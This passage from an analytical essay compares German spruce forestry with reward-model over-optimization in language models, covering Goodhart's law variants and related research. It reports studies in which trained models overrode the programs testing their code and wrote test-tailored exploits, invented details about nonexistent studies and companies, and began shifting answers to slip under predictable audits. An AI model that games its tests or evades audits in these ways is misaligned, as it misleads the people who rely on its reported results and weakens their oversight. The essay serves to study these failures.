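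The argument depends on leaders waiting. One commenter doubted that they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Dai also mentioned a counterargument he attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a visible problem may build the skills needed for a less visible one. In a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai felt some hopelessness about explaining all the problems on his list to the relevant people, but hoped that future AI advisers might understand the problems.

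Dai doesn't mention Scott in the post, but the two agree that powerful people act on what they can see and neglect the rest. Dai wants leaders to see more, while Scott thought people were often safer when the state saw less of them.

### The lessons people draw

People who cite Scott, or who write about proxies and monocultures in AI, draw several lessons that are easy to run together:

| Lesson | Matching part of the forestry story | Examples in writing on AI and measurement |
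|---|---|---|
| Proxies fail under pressure | Timber yield stood in for the value of the forest | Manheim and Garrabrant; *Goodhart's Law* |
| Optimizers destroy what they don't measure | Villagers lost pasture, and animals lost dead wood and undergrowth | Schmer-Galunder |
| Early success misleads | The first spruce crop was excellent | Schmer-Galunder |
| Central designers lack local knowledge | Officials managed woods from tables | *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* |

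The remedy depends on the lesson. Someone worried about proxies might choose a better measure or optimize the existing one less aggressively. Neither change would help people whose interests the designers knowingly left out. Those people need a say in the decision. If early success is the danger, designers need longer tests and a way to reverse course.

The lesson about local knowledge is the hardest to draw from the forestry story. Villagers knew where their cows could graze, but they knew no more than the foresters about soil fungi. Scott's chapters on farming provide better examples.

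This lesson also applies less clearly to modern AI. Scott contrasted *mētis* with *techne*, knowledge that people can set out as explicit rules. In *High Modernism made our world*, an essay written after Scott's death in 2024, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that a large language model is neither. It simplifies the text it learns from, but not into explicit rules, and it may capture some of the unspoken knowledge that older planners missed. Farrell leaves open whether this will ease the problems Scott described or make them worse.

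### Dissent from Scott's lesson

The economist Paul Seabright raised a more basic objection in a 1999 review of Scott's book. He described how a wealthy couple, Aimé and Véronique Guibert, bought a vineyard in the Languedoc in the early 1970s. They had never made wine and relied on two professors, who told them the site was ideal in theory and careful science could produce a great wine there. Their first declared vintage, in 1978, won extravagant praise, and the wine became a great success.

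Seabright said that when he began telling people this story, nobody believed it would end well. He argued that people enjoy stories in which textbook knowledge fails, but forget this preference when their children fall ill or they board an aeroplane. He thought Scott was telling stories without noticing this bias.

One successful vineyard is weak evidence of how often experts are right, and a LessWrong commenter replied that Seabright was doing some storytelling too. But Seabright's point about readers fits what happened to the forestry story. Rao and Alexander both left out the first crop, the part in which textbook forestry worked. Alexander's closing doubts show that readers can resist the bias. The Roots of Progress, a newsletter about the history of human progress, also praised the book's stories while rejecting its philosophical conclusion.

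A 2026 essay on LessWrong argues more broadly against the lesson that local knowledge is good and planning is bad. It points out that scientific agriculture feeds most of the world's eight billion people and that the Green Revolution, which spread high-yield crops in the twentieth century, saved millions from starvation. It also argues that people often want to escape *mētis*. A farming family may know exactly which crops to plant together, but one bad guess about the weather can leave the children hungry, so the parents hope the children will get government jobs.

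According to the essay, a Prussian-style plantation looks terrible but is clearly more predictable than a natural forest. That is plausible as long as conditions stay much the same, but no felling plan had allowed for the loss of so much spruce after 2018.

Commenters also questioned the main example. One argued that the Green Revolution wasn't imposed from above, because the Mexican government told the plant breeder Norman Borlaug not to pursue it and the Indian government resisted it for years. Another suggested that the important difference is between spreading something that has already worked, with variations, and spreading something that planners only think will work. German spruce partly fits both descriptions, because foresters had seen it grow well before they planted it on a huge scale, but hardly any of them had seen a second crop on the same ground.

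## How far does the comparison with machine learning hold?

The closest AI counterpart to a spruce plantation is probably a language model trained on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

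| Part | German forestry | Language model trained from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Everything the owner and the neighbours wanted from the forest | Accurate and useful answers |
| Proxy | Timber volume, yearly income or land value | The reward model's score |
| Model | Yield tables and the normal forest | The reward model |
| Optimizer | Foresters choosing species and rotations | The training algorithm |
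| Feedback | Felling accounts and repeated measurements | New ratings, tests and complaints |
| Environment | Soil, weather, insects and buyers | Users, their requests and whatever the model can act on |

A reward model does two jobs that were separate in forestry. It estimates how good an answer is, and its estimate is also the score used in training. A yield table only forecast the timber, and someone eventually measured the logs. If the table predicted 700 m³ and the stand held 500, the owner got 500. A language model whose answers exploit an error in the reward model still gets the full score, and training won't correct this unless someone checks the answers independently.

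### Which version of Goodhart's law fits?

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks lucky errors. Suppose a forester tests spruce seed from many places and chooses the seed from the plot that grew 4 m³ a year more than average. If half the variation between plots is luck, the same seed should grow only 2 m³ above average elsewhere, though the forester still gains by choosing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to deal with, because a forecaster can allow for it statistically. Very large errors are more dangerous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi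 and Hoang (2024) proved that how common such errors are determines whether pushing a measure further is merely useless or harmful.

The extremal variant occurs when people push a measure beyond the conditions in which it tracked the goal. Lowland spruce is a good example. Foresters knew that spruce produced a lot of timber where it already grew well, and they then planted it on lower, warmer ground, where that experience was a poor guide. The changed climate after 2018 is a separate problem, because it would have come whatever they had planted.

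In the causal variant, acting on the measure changes the relationship that made it useful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and then builds so many that they slow the wind. Scott's explanation of the second crop has the same structure, because planting spruce removed the broadleaves that had supposedly built up the soil. But the German evidence is not strong enough to make this an excellent example. The sal forests of Bengal are a better one, since fire protection ended the burning that had produced the good young trees.

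Language models can fail in this way too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suggest that good answers may tend to be long because they contain more information. A reward model could then learn to favour length, and training on its scores would produce longer answers that are no better.

The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own aims, such as someone who breeds cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. It doesn't apply to the foresters' measure of timber, because trees don't grow differently when measured. Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see it in their experiments either, because their models were too weak.

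*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes later models that learned to override the program testing their work in one coding task. In a different task, they wrote code tailored to the tests they could see, and 5 to 40 percent of the solutions that passed those tests looked like exploits. People can disagree about whether such a model has aims of its own, but nothing in the forestry case resembles this behaviour.

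### What happens to whatever the objective omits?

None of the four variants describes the villagers' losses very well. Timber volume had never tracked how much pasture a village had, so there was no relationship that could break down. A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes these losses better.

In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world. The attributes compete for shared resources, so once those run out, more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine maximizes it.

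If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could reduce one of those attributes a little and use the freed resources to raise its objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person can end up worse off by any amount. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough to cause a loss of any size.

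Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. It has four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The same limit works for an invented forest with two attributes, timber (*T*) and dead wood (*D*):

*T*² + *D*² ≤ 100

Suppose people value the two equally, so the total value is *T* + *D*, but the foresters maximize only *T*.

| Timber | Dead wood | Total value |
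|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the foresters make people better off. The total peaks when the forest has equal amounts of timber and dead wood, then falls below its starting level. The loss stops when no dead wood is left. Someone who looked only at the timber column would see steady improvement. A much larger loss would require an attribute that does far more harm at its minimum, such as the stability of a slope above a village.

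Pasture, firewood and leaf litter fit the model's assumptions fairly well, since they competed with timber for land, wood or nutrients. Soil does not fit, because the model assumes that giving up an attribute left out of the objective always frees resources for the objective, and a forester who ruins the soil gets less timber. A machine that could predict the effects of soil damage would have a reason to protect the soil even if its objective included only timber, unless it heavily discounted later crops. The foresters in Scott's story fail at growing timber, which was their own goal, whereas in the model the stated objective keeps improving. The theorem therefore supports the part of the story about villagers and wildlife, but not the part about failing spruce.

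Real foresters also never optimized completely. Courts upheld grazing rights, people stole wood, and some owners kept their beech. NeurIPS reviewers had doubts about the assumptions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) too. One wrote that the paper relied heavily on the assumption that more of everything is always better, and that its setting was too restricted to apply directly to real training problems.

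Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Another reviewer objected that if the objective didn't mention the height of a growing tree, the machine would have to keep cutting the tree back. The second remedy is for the person to revise the objective regularly. In their model, this guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing, the person knows which attributes matter most at the time, and the world changes little between revisions.

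### Ignorance or competence?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an AI agent that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers provide an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount produces valuable results. They acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been harmless and that developers could usually fix them by changing the objective.

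One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. An agent acting at random could do little damage, because it would struggle even to get a change accepted, but a much more capable one could do a great deal. The danger here comes from the agent's capability, which is almost the reverse of the forestry story, in which planners fail because they know too little.

Foresters were weak optimizers by the standard of machine learning. They had only a few species to choose from and no way to test thousands of planting schemes. Both their failures and the success of many plantations are therefore poor evidence about what a very capable optimizer would do.

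### Measuring over-optimization directly

AI researchers can study failing proxies without relying on an analogy. Gao and colleagues used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained other reward models on its choices. They then optimized against these proxies and scored the results with the original, or "gold", reward model. The gold score rose at first, then stalled or fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with methods that don't train a separate reward model.

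How far developers can safely go depends on how much they know about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest real improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Here *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and *K* measures how far optimization has moved the language model's answers from the original ones. Once *K* is larger than log *M*, optimizing harder brings no further real gain and may do harm. More data helps little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40 percent. The exact formula is uncertain because one without the square root fitted nearly as well in some tests, but both give strongly diminishing returns.

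Training favors the answers that the reward model scores highest, so errors in those scores matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimization comes mainly from such errors. A reward model can rank ordinary answers correctly and still cause over-optimization if it misjudges the best few percent, which is another example of the extremal variant.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain in the proxy score was not matched by the gold score. If the proxy score rises by 2 units and the gold score by 1, half the gain is not real. In their experiments this share was 41 to 66 percent by the end of training. Gold scores levelled off but barely fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point.

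The language models learned to produce whatever their reward model scored highly. One reward model gave high scores to confident detail, and language models trained with it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests. Another gave high scores to the appearance of diligence, and language models trained with it left 67 or 98 percent of factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

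*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in a model trained on legal questions but rewarded only for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent, mainly because it stopped giving a properly formatted answer. The reward encouraged such long responses that the model often reached the length limit before it got to the answer line.

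These experiments are better evidence about AI than forestry is, but they have limits. Sahoo and Shenk deliberately used a reward that ignored whether answers were correct, which few developers would do. In the other experiments, "true quality" was the score from another AI model, which can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues' language models were also small.

### Does fast feedback solve the problem?

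Sahoo and Shenk's training run took about 4.2 hours, whereas a spruce rotation takes about a century, long enough for roughly 200,000 such runs one after another. Sahoo and Shenk could discover the collapse by checking a few hundred answers and start again the same day. The South Australian foresters, who were quick by the standards of forestry, needed decades to reverse the decline in their forests.

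Speed also allows stronger optimization. In those 4.2 hours, the algorithm scored about 15,000 answers and adjusted the model 476 times. No forester could try 15,000 ways of planting a hillside and keep the features that scored best.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy helps weigh these two effects. Their proof depends on the speed of change multiplied by the time between revisions. Foresters who convert 1 percent of a forest each year and wait 80 years for the first result will have converted 80 percent of it by then. A company that gives every user a new model on the same day reaches 100 percent immediately, even if it notices a problem within a month. If it gives the model to only 1 percent of users for that month, it can limit the damage far more easily than the foresters could.

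This works only if the problem appears within the month. Developers get quick results for anything they can score during training, but they can't quickly find out whether people who rely on a model for ten years will lose skills, or whether one culture's values will gradually crowd out others. They have to wait to see harms like these, much as foresters did.

Frequent checks can also lose their value if training uses them. Wang and colleagues audited some answers during training by scoring them with the gold reward and penalizing any that the proxy had overrated by too much. When the audits followed a predictable rule, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit. This is only an early sign of evasion, but trees can't adapt to an inspection schedule. Random audits were just as efficient. For the same expected penalty, frequent mild audits worked better than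 rare severe ones.

### Starting again

A forester who replants a failed stand has to use whatever soil the last crop left behind, whereas a developer can go back to an exact copy of an earlier model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) show how useful this is. They took a small language model through four rounds of training, collecting new preferences and building a new reward model each time. Over-optimization shrank but didn't disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round.

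Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable approach. When they continued training a model that had already over-optimized, it often failed to recover. Replanting a forest is more like continuing with the damaged model. But restoring an earlier model doesn't undo what the later one did outside the laboratory, such as deleting a company's files, and a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

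### Who could see the problem, and how far did it spread?

Anyone could walk into a spruce plantation and see the straight rows and missing undergrowth. Villagers petitioned against such forests, and professors wrote books against them. What a language model has learned is much harder to see from its internal numbers, and its answers can look better than they are. Every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from their trained model's answers passed an automatic check of its form, which doesn't show that the case exists.

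Visible problems didn't bring quick change in forestry, though. About a century passed between Gayer's book and the large state programmes to convert pure stands. Some of the important changes in the forest were also underground, where neither side could see them.

Many governments and private owners planted Germany's spruce over more than a century. They made different choices, so people could compare Baden with Saxony, for example. A widely used AI model, by contrast, can repeat the same error to all its users on one day. Still, having many forest owners didn't prevent the shared losses after 2018, because so many had chosen spruce.

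AI companies could make the same mistake if they all built on similar models. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same comparisons but started from different base models, and the reward models failed in almost opposite ways. Using different base models may therefore keep systems from all failing in the same way, although it didn't prevent failure in this experiment.

### Which inferences survive?

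Each difference rules out some conclusions that people might draw from the forest and leaves others standing:

| Difference | Doesn't carry over to AI | Still carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Trees don't respond to being measured | The forest as a guide to how an AI might evade its tests | A proxy can fail even if nobody cheats |
| Training gives results much sooner | The expectation that mistakes will stay hidden for a generation | Early success is weak evidence about slow effects |
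| Developers can restore an earlier model | The idea that every failed attempt damages the next one | Harm outside the system may be permanent |
| People could see and debate the forest | Any confidence that outsiders will spot an AI's faults by looking | Warnings may change little if acting on them is expensive |
| Many owners planted over many decades | The expectation that mistakes will spread slowly | People who make similar choices can suffer losses at the same time |

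The villagers' losses are relevant to AI despite all five differences, because those losses didn't depend on slow results or on ignorance of the forest. People harmed by an AI system would benefit from faster feedback only if someone measured the harm and the company had a reason to respond.
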